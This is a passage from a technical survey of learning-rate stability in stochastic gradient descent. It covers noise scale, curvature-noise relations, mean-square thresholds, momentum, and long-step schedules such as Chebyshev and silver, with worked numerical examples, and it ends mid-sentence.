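The noise ratio is the noise scale divided by the batch size. *OpenGNS* trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and in the well-tuned runs the noise scale ended between about 0.5 million and 1 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word). At a batch of about 1 million tokens, the noise ratio is between 0.5 and 1, and noise lowers the worst-case ceiling by a third to a half. At 131,000 tokens, the ratio is between 4 and 8. The runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so these figures describe the limits that would apply to plain SGD at the same parameters.

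The measured noise scale also depends on the learning rate. For one model at a fixed batch size, it varied nearly tenfold when the learning rate was 8 or 16 times the baseline. When each batch size had a suitable learning rate, runs with batches from 131,000 to 2 million tokens had similar noise scales throughout training.

The noise scale is a less reliable guide to the best batch size. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly by restarting training from a checkpoint with several batch sizes, running each branch for 2 billion tokens, and taking the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches. This size levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, while the noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two didn't follow the same trend. *OpenGNS* also found that the noise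 scale was too low for its language models, though by much less, and too high for its image classifiers.

One likely reason is that the simple noise scale leaves out the Hessian. The full noise scale, B₀, is larger whenever the loss curves more along the noise than along the gradient. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* accordingly treats the simple version as a rough guide to where larger batches stop helping, not as an exact estimator. The optimizer may be another reason, since the theory assumes SGD but these models were trained with Adam variants.

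### Is gradient noise proportional to the Hessian?

Theoretical work often assumes that Σ = cH for some constant c. Then tr(Σ) = c tr(H) and tr(HΣ) = c tr(H²), so

tr(HΣ) = tr(Σ) · tr(H²)/tr(H).

The same Hessian-vector product Hv gives estimates of both traces when v is a random vector with entries of ±1, because vᵀHv averages to tr(H) and ‖Hv‖² averages to tr(H²).

The assumption has some basis. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the model's probabilities match those in the data, the Hessian equals the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient for example i. Near a minimum, that average is about equal to Σ. For losses whose gradients are a prediction error times the network's sensitivity to its parameters, *TPV* (2025) derives a weaker link, between the trace of the noise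 covariance and the trace of an approximate curvature matrix. This link requires the size of the errors to be roughly unrelated to the sensitivities.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the first condition fails in practice. Training labels are fixed, so a matching model would have to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinite weights. Also, doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples Σ, so c can't be a universal constant.

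The measured noise variance along the top 1,000 Hessian eigenvectors of single fully connected layers grew as λ^γ, where λ is the eigenvalue. γ was close to 1 for squared-error losses and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. A proposed explanation is that the noise depends on the average of the squared single-example curvatures, whereas the Hessian is the average of the curvatures themselves. Near a minimum where no single-example loss curves downwards, this keeps γ between 1 and 2.

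The exponent γ can change the ceiling considerably. For a Hessian with one eigenvalue of 20 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, the average curvature along the noise, tr(HΣ)/tr(Σ), is 4.2 if γ = 1, 8.6 if γ = 1.4 and 16.2 if γ = 2. Where noise dominates, assuming γ = 1 when it is really 1.4 makes the ceiling about twice too high. No single γ fits a whole network either, since the exponent fell towards the output layer and the combined layers didn't follow one power law. The direct estimate doesn't need γ and takes the same amount of computation, one Hessian-vector product per round.

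### Comparing the estimated maximum with the rate in use

Kalra and colleagues compared their measured one-step limit with the learning rate η used to train small CIFAR-10 networks. Once the curvature reached 2/η, the limit fluctuated around η. The limit computed from λ_max was lower because λ_max tended to stay above 2/η.

They also measured how large a step computed on one kind of data could be before it raised the loss on another. They computed updates to a trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on mixtures of mathematics and general web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the limit for the loss on web text was about ten times lower than the limits for the other tasks. The maximum rate therefore depends on the data on which the loss must not rise.

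Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues (2026) estimated a maximum for each step in transformers trained at different rates. They compared ordinary attention with "consensus", a replacement that exchanges information only between nearby positions. From the final checkpoint of each run, they warmed up AdamW and took 25 more steps. At each step, one Hessian-vector product along the update gave the rate at which the quadratic model predicts no change in loss. The share of "stable" steps is the share for which this maximum was above the training rate. These are the results for text models with 193 million parameters:

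| Training rate | Attention: median maximum | Attention: stable steps | Consensus: median maximum | Consensus: stable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 92% | 0.02 | 100% |
| 0.00075 | 0.00000064 | 0% | 0.0084 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.00000035 | 0% | 0.0049 | 92% |

Across text, DNA and protein models, the median maximum learning rate was typically below the rate used in training in runs that ended with a poor loss. The estimate therefore identifies unhealthy runs after the fact, but it is much less useful as a forecast. At the end of the attention run at 0.0005, the median maximum was nine times the rate in use, which suggests the rate could be raised substantially. But the run at 0.00075, only 50% higher, ended at parameters where the median maximum was about 1/1,200 of its rate.

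These maxima also use the same batch for the gradient and the Hessian, so they can be higher than the maxima for the training loss. For the 193-million-parameter models, the batches had 64 examples, compared with 512 in training, so the measured updates were noisier than the ones that trained the models.

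## What learning rate keeps SGD stable over many steps if curvature is fixed?

The one-step ceiling depends on the parameters θ, so it can change at every step. On a quadratic loss, the stability threshold does not depend on θ, because every step applies the same random rule to the error x = θ − θ*, where θ* is the minimum. Each step multiplies x by a matrix and may add noise. The run is stable in the mean if the average of x over random mini-batches stays bounded, and stable in mean square if the average of ‖x‖² does. Mean-square stability is stricter, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the average of x but not in the average of ‖x‖².

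### Additive noise leaves the threshold at 2/λ_max

Suppose first that the mini-batch gradient is Hx + e, where the error e has the same covariance Σ/B at every point. This is additive noise. One step gives

x_new = (I − ηH)x − ηe.

Since e averages to zero, the mean of x follows ordinary gradient descent. Let mᵢ be the mean square of x along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, and sᵢ the variance of single-example gradients along it. The noise is independent of x, so the cross term averages to zero and

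mᵢ,new = (1 − ηλᵢ)²mᵢ + η²sᵢ/B.

The factor (1 − ηλᵢ)² is below 1 exactly when ηλᵢ is between 0 and 2. The threshold is therefore 2/λ_max, as without noise, however large the noise is. Each step adds the same amount of noise whatever the size of the error, so the noise can't compound. The mean square settles at

mᵢ = ηsᵢ / (Bλᵢ(2 − ηλᵢ)).

The expected loss above the minimum is then ½Σλᵢmᵢ, which is the noise floor. For a parabola with curvature 20 and s/B = 1, the threshold is 0.1 and the floor depends on η as follows:

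| Learning rate η | Loss at the floor | Average squared gradient | 2E‖g‖²/E[ĝᵀHĝ] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0028 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.017 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.09 | 0.225 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.099 | 2.5 | 99 | 0.099 |

Many theories of SGD replace its steps with a continuous-time differential equation, which drops the ηλᵢ from 2 − ηλᵢ. At η = 0.09 this makes the predicted floor ten times too low. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that the continuous-time approximation always underestimates the fluctuations, and that the gap grows without limit as the learning rate approaches the value at which SGD diverges.

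### At the noise floor, the averaged ceiling equals η

The last column of the table is the one-step ceiling with its numerator and denominator averaged separately over the positions SGD visits. It matches the learning rate in every row because SGD at a fixed rate settles, as noted earlier, where the slope's gain and the curvature's cost cancel on average:

η = 2E‖g‖²/E[ĝᵀHĝ].

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derives this relation for any loss on which the probability distribution of the parameters becomes stationary, meaning it stops changing. The relation generally has extra terms in η² and higher powers, but on a quadratic loss those terms vanish and it is exact, whatever the shape of the noise.

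On a quadratic, Yaida's other main relation puts the loss floor at an expected ηE‖ĝ‖²/4 above the minimum. Both relations require a stationary distribution, which some losses don't have. With unregularized cross-entropy, for instance, the parameters can grow forever as the model becomes more confident.

A ceiling measured at the floor is therefore a poor guide to the stability threshold. In the table, it is 0.01 for a run that could safely use a rate nine times higher and 0.099 for a run just below divergence. It shows only that the loss has stopped falling on average. The section on mini-batch training gives measurements of the relation in networks.

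### Sampling noise lowers the threshold

Real mini-batches don't produce additive noise. Each one has its own Hessian H_B, so the gradient error changes with x. If one setting of the parameters fits every example, the gradient is H_B x and a step gives

x_new = (I − ηH_B)x.

The noise now multiplies the error instead of adding to it. With one parameter, let the single-example curvatures have mean λ and variance v. Every step multiplies the mean square of x by

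E(1 − ηh)² = (1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B,

where h is the mini-batch curvature. This is below 1 when

η < 2λ / (λ² + v/B).

The earlier two-example model has curvatures 1 and 9, so λ = 5 and v = 16. With one example per step, the stability threshold is 10/41, or about 0.24. This equals the one-step ceiling because the loss is proportional to x², so the average loss grows or shrinks with the mean of x².

Now suppose that the model predicts ax from a single input a, and that a is Gaussian with mean zero and variance λ. The loss for one example is ½a²x², so its curvature is a². The average of a⁴ for a Gaussian is 3λ², which makes the variance of the curvature 2λ². The threshold becomes

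η < 2B / ((B + 2)λ),

which is 2/(3λ) at B = 1. At λ = 20 it is 0.033, a third of the noise-free 0.1.

Mean-square stability describes an average over runs, and rare runs can dominate that average. At η = 0.25, a step in the two-example model multiplies x by 0.75 if it draws the flat example and by −1.25 if it draws the steep one, with equal chances. The mean square of x grows by 6% a step, but in a run that draws both examples equally often, |x| shrinks by 6% every two steps. The growth comes from the few runs that draw the steep example unusually often. If stability only means that a typical run converges, the model is stable for η up to 0.26 and again between 0.85 and 1.11. At η = 1, the first draw of the flat example moves x exactly to the minimum.

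Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, note that this weaker notion can allow several separate intervals of learning rates. It also predicts convergence far beyond the gradient-descent threshold, but they note that extensive experiments on networks did not find such convergence. Their own analysis uses the mean square.

### The trace condition

With many parameters, sampling noise lets error in one direction create error in all the others. Take a linear model with a vector a of Gaussian inputs, called features, and a target that the model can fit exactly. The loss for one example is ½(aᵀx)², its Hessian is aaᵀ, and H is the average of aaᵀ. Let cᵢ be the mean square of x along the i-th eigenvector. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, derive a recursion for the error that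 reduces to

cᵢ,new = (1 − ηλᵢ)²cᵢ + (η²/B)(λᵢ²cᵢ + λᵢS), where S = Σλⱼcⱼ.

S is twice the expected loss, so the term λᵢS adds noise to every direction in proportion to the total loss, even in directions where the error was zero.

At the threshold, some pattern of errors exactly reproduces itself from one step to the next. Setting cᵢ,new = cᵢ and solving gives

cᵢ = ηS / (2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ).

Multiplying by λᵢ and summing over i puts S on both sides, so S cancels. SGD is stable in mean square when

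Σ ηλᵢ / (2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ) < 1,

with every denominator positive. No denominator exceeds 2B, so the sum is always more than η tr(H)/(2B). A stable learning rate must therefore satisfy

η < 2B / tr(H).

Many flat directions can therefore limit the learning rate as much as one steep direction. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of 20 and eighty of 1, so tr(H) = 100. The table compares the exact threshold with the trace limit and with the limit from the steep direction alone.

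| Batch size B | 2B/tr(H) | Steep direction alone, 2B/((B + 2)λ_max) | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| full batch | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At B = 1, the flat directions contribute 72% of the sum and the trace sets the limit. At B = 100, the steep direction contributes 96%. The change happens around B = tr(H)/λ_max, which is 5 here. This ratio is roughly the number of directions, each as steep as the steepest one, that would give the same total curvature.

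The one-step ceiling can be above or below this threshold. At B = 1, if the whole error lies along one flat direction, the ceiling is 0.004, because the noise from that error also reaches the steep direction. At η = 0.01 the expected loss rises for four steps, to 5.7% above its starting value. It drops below its starting value at step 13 and eventually shrinks by about 1% a step. If the whole error lies along the steep direction, the ceiling is 0.031. At η = 0.025 the first step lowers the expected loss by 20%, but the loss later grows by about 4% a step.

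Label noise, meaning random errors in the targets, does not change the threshold. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, solve this case exactly. Let r be the sum in the trace condition and σ² the variance of the label errors. Their result gives an expected loss of

½σ² · r/(1 − r)

above the minimum, which becomes infinite at r = 1, exactly where SGD loses stability. In the example with B = 10 and η = 0.04, the floor is 0.15σ², and a calculation with additive noise gives 0.12σ². At η = 0.079, just below the threshold, the true floor is 7.0σ² and the additive calculation gives 0.35σ². Additive noise is thus a fair approximation at small rates and a very bad one near the threshold.

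The Gaussian assumption matters because the threshold depends on the fourth moments of the features. Features with constant squared size give no curvature noise in one dimension, while heavier-tailed features give more than Gaussian ones do. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the Gaussian theory accurately predicted the test loss of wide networks trained on standard image datasets. Those networks behave almost like linear models, so the result is weaker evidence for the Gaussian model in ordinary networks.

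### An exact threshold for a finite dataset

Mulayoff and Michaeli remove the Gaussian assumption. They study SGD near an interpolating minimum, where every example's gradient is zero and no example's loss curves downwards. The dataset has n examples, and each mini-batch contains B different ones. Write Hᵢ for the Hessian of example i, and ⊗ for the Kronecker product, which collects all the products of an entry of one matrix with an entry of another. Their threshold is

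η = 2 / λ_max(C†D),

where

- C = ½(H ⊗ I + I ⊗ H), and C† is its pseudo-inverse;
- D = (1 − p)H ⊗ H + p · (average of Hᵢ ⊗ Hᵢ);
- p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), which is about 1/B when the dataset is much larger than the batch.

With one parameter, this reduces to 2λ/(λ² + pv). In general, the number of entries in each of C and D is the fourth power of the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that is 10²⁴ entries, too many to compute the formula directly.

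The form of D has a simple interpretation. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that mini-batch SGD has the same stability threshold as an algorithm that takes a full-batch step with probability 1 − p and a single-example step with probability p. At B = 100, for example, about one step in a hundred uses a single example. They conclude that the threshold never falls as the batch grows, and that even moderate batches bring it close to 2/λ_max.

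What counts as moderate depends on how much the single-example Hessians vary. In the Gaussian example, each one has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which averages tr(H) = 100, while the largest eigenvalue of H is 20. At η = 0.09, a full-batch step multiplies the steep error by −0.8, while a typical single-example step multiplies the error along its own direction by about −8. The mean square of the error grows if one step in ten uses a single example, but not if one in a hundred does.

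Mulayoff and Michaeli also derive a batch size that guarantees a stability threshold within a chosen fraction of 2/λ_max. For Gaussian features, this batch size is proportional to a number between tr(H)/λ_max and tr(H)/λ_max + 1. In the example, a batch of 48 is enough to come within 10%. If the trace were 1,000 times λ_max, the same guarantee would need a batch of about 9,000. The trace condition and the mixture result therefore agree, and a "moderate" batch size is several times tr(H)/λ_max.

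Two simpler upper limits on the threshold use quantities that are easier to estimate in networks. The first is 2λ_max/(λ_max² + pV), where V is the variance of the single-example curvatures along the top eigenvector. For Gaussian features it matches the steep-direction column of the table. The second uses the trace and the summed squares of the Hessians' entries:

η ≤ 2tr(H) / ((1 − p)‖H‖_F² + p · average of ‖Hᵢ‖_F²),

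where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. In the example it gives 0.0182 at B = 1, against an exact threshold of 0.0178. The smaller of the two limits is within about 4% of the exact threshold at all three batch sizes, but both remain upper limits, so a rate below them is not guaranteed to be stable.

Mulayoff and Michaeli tested their theory on networks with one hidden layer, trained on a subset of MNIST. They started from large weights, where the nearby minima were too sharp to be stable, and gradually raised the learning rate. The sharpness of the final minimum almost exactly matched 2/η at batch sizes of 32 and above, and was lower at smaller batch sizes. For batches of one and two, a computable lower limit on λ_max(C†D) matched 2/η over a wide range of learning rates, as the theory predicts for runs at the edge of stability. They designed the runs to end at that edge,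 so the match tests the formula but doesn't show that ordinary training ends there.

The same threshold holds at minima that do not fit every example, provided no single-example loss curves downwards. The error then levels off above zero. In directions where H is zero, however, single-example gradients can still move the parameters and nothing pulls them back, so the parameters take a random walk. This changes the model without changing its training loss.

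### Momentum can raise or lower the threshold

Momentum methods move along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. In Polyak's version, also known as heavy-ball momentum, the step is

v_new = βv + ĝ, θ_new = θ − ηv_new,

where β is between 0 and 1 and often 0.9. Nesterov's version computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, reached by continuing the previous move. With exact gradients, the classical thresholds are

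- 2(1 + β)/λ_max for Polyak;
- 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)λ_max) for Nesterov.

With λ_max = 20 and β = 0.9, the largest stable learning rate is 0.19 for Polyak momentum and 0.068 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 0.1 for plain gradient descent. Polyak momentum can therefore stabilize a learning rate that is too high for plain gradient descent. For example, at η = 0.15 and curvature 20, gradient descent with Polyak momentum diverges when β is below 0.5 and converges when it is above 0.5. In the 2020 study of finite learning rates, divergence occurred at the momentum value that this condition implies, while the continuous-time theory predicted no divergence.

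Mini-batch noise has the opposite effect, because the running sum accumulates it. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, derive the exact Polyak threshold for one parameter with mean curvature λ and single-example curvature variance v:

1/η = λ/(2(1 + β)) + v/(2Bλ(1 − β)).

The first term comes from the average curvature and shrinks as β rises, while the second comes from sampling noise and grows. For a Gaussian feature, momentum raises the threshold only when B is above 2(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 38 at β = 0.9. When noise dominates, SGD with momentum has nearly the same stability limit as plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − β). Andreyev and colleagues prove that this also holds with many parameters when the learning rate is small.

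For Gaussian features with many directions, the formula of Ziyin and colleagues gives the Polyak version of the trace condition:

Σ ηλᵢ / (2B(1 − β) − (B(1 − β)/(1 + β) + 1)ηλᵢ) < 1.

Setting β = 0 recovers the plain condition. For Nesterov momentum, Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, prove an exact criterion for random quadratics. The averaged dynamics must be stable, and the noise must fit a "noise budget", the factor by which it could grow before the mean square diverged. Applying both results to the example with eigenvalues 20 and 1 gives these thresholds at β = 0.9:

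| Batch size B | Plain SGD | Polyak | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.121 | 0.066 |
| full batch | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.068 |

At B = 1, Polyak and Nesterov momentum each lower the threshold about ninefold. At B = 100, Polyak momentum raises it. Nesterov momentum lowers it in every row, which agrees with a theorem of Sharma and colleagues that increasing β at a fixed learning rate can only shrink the noise budget. A stable Nesterov setting therefore remains stable at any smaller β.

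Their criterion also covers distributed training, where each worker takes several local SGD steps before a central optimizer applies momentum to the average of the workers' updates. If the local steps are stable in mean square and the averaged dynamics are stable, the combined process is stable once workers take enough steps between exchanges. If the local steps are unstable, taking more of them between exchanges eventually makes the combined process unstable at any central learning rate and momentum. Averaging over more workers reduces the noise, but the number of workers needed can grow exponentially with the number of local steps.

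The advantage of Nesterov over Polyak at small and medium batches depends on the eigenvalues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, consider Gaussian features whose j-th eigenvalue falls as j^(−q), with q above 1. For large batches and β close to 1, the largest stable rate scales as

- a constant for plain SGD;
- the smaller of 1 and B(1 − β) for Polyak;
- the smaller of 1 and B^q(1 − β) for Nesterov.

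These rules omit constant factors, so they show how the threshold changes but not its value. With q = 1.5, B = 100 and β = 0.999, the Polyak expression is 0.1, while the Nesterov expression is already at its limit of 1. The look-ahead gradient makes Nesterov momentum act like Polyak momentum with β replaced by β(1 − ηλ), so the effect of past noise fades sooner in steep directions. Wang and colleagues confirmed the scaling in simulations of the same model. Like Ziyin and colleagues, they also found that label noise affects the floor but not the threshold.

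### Where the parameters go after instability

All these thresholds assume a fixed quadratic, on which an unstable run keeps moving away from the minimum. On a real loss, the curvature changes as the parameters move, and Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that the run may settle at another point where λ_max(C†D) is lower. Gradient descent has such a stabilizing mechanism, but they leave open whether SGD does. Sharma and colleagues also note that their analysis does not capture later recovery from a local instability.

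Linear analysis at a minimum can predict that gradient descent will leave it, but not how high the loss will then rise or where the run will converge. For example, the loss L = (θ₁θ₂ − 1)² has minima at all points with θ₁θ₂ = 1. At (3, 1/3) the sharpness is 18.2, so the threshold for η is 0.11. Gradient descent at η = 0.2 from the nearby point (3, 0.34) leaves that minimum, and the loss climbs from 0.0004 to 15 in six steps. The sixth step ends at about (2.27, 2.15), and the seventh jumps to (−1.08, −1.38), where the loss is 0.24. The run then converges to a minimum near (−0.84, −1.19), where the sharpness is 4.2, well below 2/η = 10.

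## Why can the best rate for one step be bad for a whole run?

On a quadratic loss, a step at learning rate η multiplies the error along each Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Each step applies the same rate to every eigenvector, so the rate that lowers the loss most now can leave errors that later steps remove only slowly. Using different rates at different steps can reduce the errors along different eigenvectors, even if some of those rates would be unstable when repeated.

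### Two steps that reach the minimum

The loss L = ½(20x² + y²) has curvatures 20 and 1. A gradient step at η = 1/20 multiplies x by 0 and y by 0.95. A second step at η = 1 multiplies x by −19 and y by 0, so the two steps reach the minimum exactly from any starting point. The second rate is ten times 2/λ_max = 0.1, but it does no harm here because the first step has already set x to zero.

In the reverse order, the step at η = 1 comes first and moves x to −19, which raises the loss 17-fold. The step at η = 1/20 then removes that error. The end point is the same because the two steps multiply each error by the same two factors in either order.

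Exact line search is the greedy alternative. At every step it uses the rate that lowers the loss most.

| Steps taken | Loss, exact line search | Loss, 1/20 then 1 | Loss, 1 then 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 1 | 171.9 | 180.5 | 3,610 |
| 2 | 140.7 | 0 | 0 |

Line search gives a lower loss after one step but a much higher loss after two. From this start, it uses η = 2/21 at every step, which multiplies x by −19/21 and y by 19/21. Both coordinates shrink by the same factor and x changes sign, so the path zigzags down the valley and the loss falls by only 18% per step. Reducing the loss a millionfold takes about 69 steps.

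Exact line search zigzags because it stops at the lowest point along each line. The slope along the line is zero there, so the next gradient is perpendicular to the step just taken. With two parameters, the search can therefore only alternate between two directions. If the ratio of the larger curvature to the smaller is κ, each step from the worst starting points multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to κ. *Acceleration via Fractal Learning Rate Schedules* (Agarwal, Goel and Zhang, 2021) cites the general result that every convex quadratic has a starting point from which exact line search is this slow.

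Exact line search can converge much faster from other starting points. *The Essential Best and Average Rate of Convergence* (2023) compared it with a recommended constant rate on phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements without their signs. Line search converged more than twice as fast, though each step took about 50% more computation.

### Chebyshev steps

Two rates were enough above because the loss had only two curvatures. Suppose instead that the curvatures can lie anywhere between m and M. After T steps, the error along a direction with curvature λ has been multiplied by

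p(λ) = (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ).

Choosing a schedule therefore means choosing a polynomial that equals 1 at λ = 0 and is as small as possible between m and M. Young solved this problem in 1953 with Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate between equal peaks across the whole interval. The best rates are

1/η_t = (M + m)/2 − ((M − m)/2) · cos((t − ½)π/T), for t = 1, …, T.

For m = 1, M = 20 and four steps, the rates are 0.580, 0.146, 0.071 and 0.052. The first two exceed 2/M = 0.1. The table compares the factor by which these rates shrink the worst-case error with the factor for the best constant rate.

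| Steps | Best constant rate | Chebyshev rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.053 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.0014 |

With Chebyshev rates, the number of steps needed grows as √κ instead of κ, which is the same improvement that momentum gives. No schedule that stays below 2/λ_max can match this, because each step then multiplies the error in the flattest direction by at least 1 − 2/κ. Agarwal and colleagues show that, when κ is large, almost half of the Chebyshev rates exceed 2/λ_max and the largest approaches 1/λ_min, which is κ times 1/λ_max.

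Without noise, the order of the rates doesn't affect the end point, but it strongly affects the path. Running the four rates from largest to smallest multiplies the error along λ = 20 by about 20 before the last two steps reduce it to 0.32 times its starting value. Running them from smallest to largest keeps that error small, but the last step multiplies any noise already present in that direction by 10.6. Agarwal and colleagues study a "fractal" order that spaces the long steps among short ones: 0.580, 0.052, 0.146, 0.071. They prove that, with this ordering, adding an error of length ε at every step displaces the result by less than a constant times κ^1.73 ε, however long the schedule is.

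A repeated eight-step schedule also kept training stable on ResNet-18, an image network, with batches of 8,192 CIFAR-10 images, even though some of its rates exceeded the largest constant rate that trained stably. The test was not designed to show better final results. On the one-parameter convex loss log cosh(x) + 0.01x², the same kind of schedule can fail to converge, because the curvature changes between the long step and the short steps meant to correct for it.

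### Long steps when the loss is not quadratic

Varying the step size is enough to speed up gradient descent on general convex losses, though this was unclear for decades. *Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026) describes the idea that settled the question, which is to mix short and long steps. Short steps are slow where the loss is flat, and long steps overshoot where it is steep. A convex function can't be arbitrarily flat for the short steps and then arbitrarily steep for the long ones, so mixing them avoids the worst case of both.

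Altschuler found the best pair of rates in 2018. If the curvature can vary from place to place between 1 and M = 20, the rates are about 0.070 and 0.149, and the larger is 49% above 2/M. Each pair of steps multiplies the worst-case distance to the minimum by 0.791, compared with 0.819 for two steps at the best constant rate. Two Chebyshev steps do better on quadratics, with a factor of 0.693, but the 0.791 bound holds for every function in this class.

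Altschuler and Parrilo extended the pair to any length with the silver step-size schedule, named after the silver ratio ρ = 1 + √2. For convex β-smooth losses, *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II* (2023) gives the i-th rate as

η_i = (1 + ρ^(ν(i) − 1))/β,

where ν(i) is the number of times 2 divides i. The rates begin 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41, 6.83, in units of 1/β. The largest of the first 63 is about 35/β, more than 17 times the classical limit. Individual steps may raise the loss, so the proof has to bound the progress of many steps together.

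*Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, 2026) shows why short steps can't do as well as the silver schedule. If none of n planned rates exceeds 2/β, then on some convex loss the final gap to the minimum is at least 1/(4n + 1) of ½β times the squared starting distance. That loss is a parabola near its minimum and a gentle straight slope further out, where short steps make little progress. The silver schedule's gap shrinks as n^(−1.27). *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) proves that no schedule fixed in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with negative rates.

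When the loss also curves upwards everywhere, the silver schedule needs a number of steps proportional to κ^0.786. For κ = 10,000, this factor is about 1,400, compared with 10,000 for a constant rate and 100 for Nesterov momentum. Planning the rates also requires knowing the length of the run. Ye and Liu prove that if one schedule has to work at every stopping time, the best possible exponent for the convergence rate drops from 1.27 to about 1.12.

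Large steps can help even more on particular losses. In logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, if some linear rule separates the classes perfectly, a large constant rate matched to the length of the run makes the loss after n steps fall roughly as 1/n². Ye and Liu's review of this work also covers a 2026 schedule that makes the loss fall faster than any power of 1/n, and improved guarantees for certain two-layer networks. These results all assume exact gradients.

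### How noise rewards small steps

Gradient noise can lead a greedy rule to choose learning rates that are too low. Wu, Ren, Liao and Grosse analysed this effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) using the noisy quadratic model, which extends Schaul and colleagues' parabola with a randomly shifted minimum to many directions. Wu and colleagues set the noise variance in each direction equal to the curvature h in that direction, a version of the assumption that noise is proportional to the Hessian.

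At a constant rate η, the earlier noise-floor formula then gives a steady excess loss, in a direction with curvature h, of

ηh / (2(2 − ηh)).

The initial error in a direction with curvature h takes about 1/(ηh) steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Lowering the learning rate η therefore quickly reduces the excess loss in steep directions but slows progress in flat ones.

In this example, the loss has two directions with curvatures 20 and 0.02. Training starts at the minimum along the steep direction and 30 units from it along the flat one, so the initial loss is 9. A planned schedule uses a learning rate of η = 0.05 for 2,000 steps and then 0.005 for 50. A greedy rule instead uses, at each step, the rate that most lowers the expected loss on that step.

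| Steps taken | Expected loss, greedy | Expected loss, planned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 7.9 | 0.66 |
| 2,050 | 7.9 | 0.19 |

The greedy rule is ahead for about the first 30 steps, because a step at 0.05 immediately adds 0.5 to the loss in the steep direction. To find the rate it settles on, let G be the squared gradient along the flat direction and m the mean square error along the steep one. The one-step formula gives η = (400m + G)/(8,000m + 400), and the steady noise level is m = η/(2 − 20η). Solving the two equations together gives

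η = G / (200 + 10G).

At the start G is 0.36, so the greedy rate is about 0.0018, or 1/28 of the planned rate. G is proportional to the square of the flat error, so the greedy rate falls further as that error shrinks. Progress therefore slows, and the greedy rule needs about 650,000 steps to reach a loss of 0.19, which the planned schedule reaches in 2,050.

The planned schedule does better because lowering the rate later can remove jitter almost at once. At η = 0.005, the excess in the steep direction shrinks by 19% a step, so 50 steps are plenty. No later change in the rate can make up for missing progress along the flat direction as quickly.

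A larger batch weakens the bias. With a batch 100 times as large, the same calculation gives a starting greedy rate of 0.064. The bias returns as the run approaches the minimum, because G falls while the noise does not.

### What happens when a learning rate is tuned on short runs

Wu and colleagues call this effect short-horizon bias. The horizon is the number of steps after which a tuning method measures the loss, which is one for a greedy rule. Meta-optimization methods, which tune learning rates by gradient descent, usually use short horizons because they must repeat the training steps thousands of times.

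Their main calculation used 1,000 directions, with a spread of curvatures chosen to be hard for gradient methods, and a run of 250 steps. They tuned learning rate and momentum together and compared three approaches:

| Schedule | Final expected loss |
|---|---|
| Optimized for the loss at step 250 | 4.25 |
| Best fixed learning rate and momentum | 42.19 |
| Greedy learning rate and momentum at each step | 63.86 |

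The greedy schedule did worse than a constant rate. It lowered the rate and momentum very early, which reduced the loss in the 50 steepest directions but left too little movement along the 50 flattest. The optimized schedule hardly reduced the loss in the steepest directions at first. It kept the rate high for about 50 steps and then lowered it, and the total loss dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues had to cap the rate so that the loss could not exceed its starting value in any direction. Without the cap, the optimization produced schedules that let the loss grow enormously partway through, which would be unstable on a real network.

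They then tested networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and momentum of 0.9. The learning rate followed

η_t = η₀ / (1 + t/5,000)^b,

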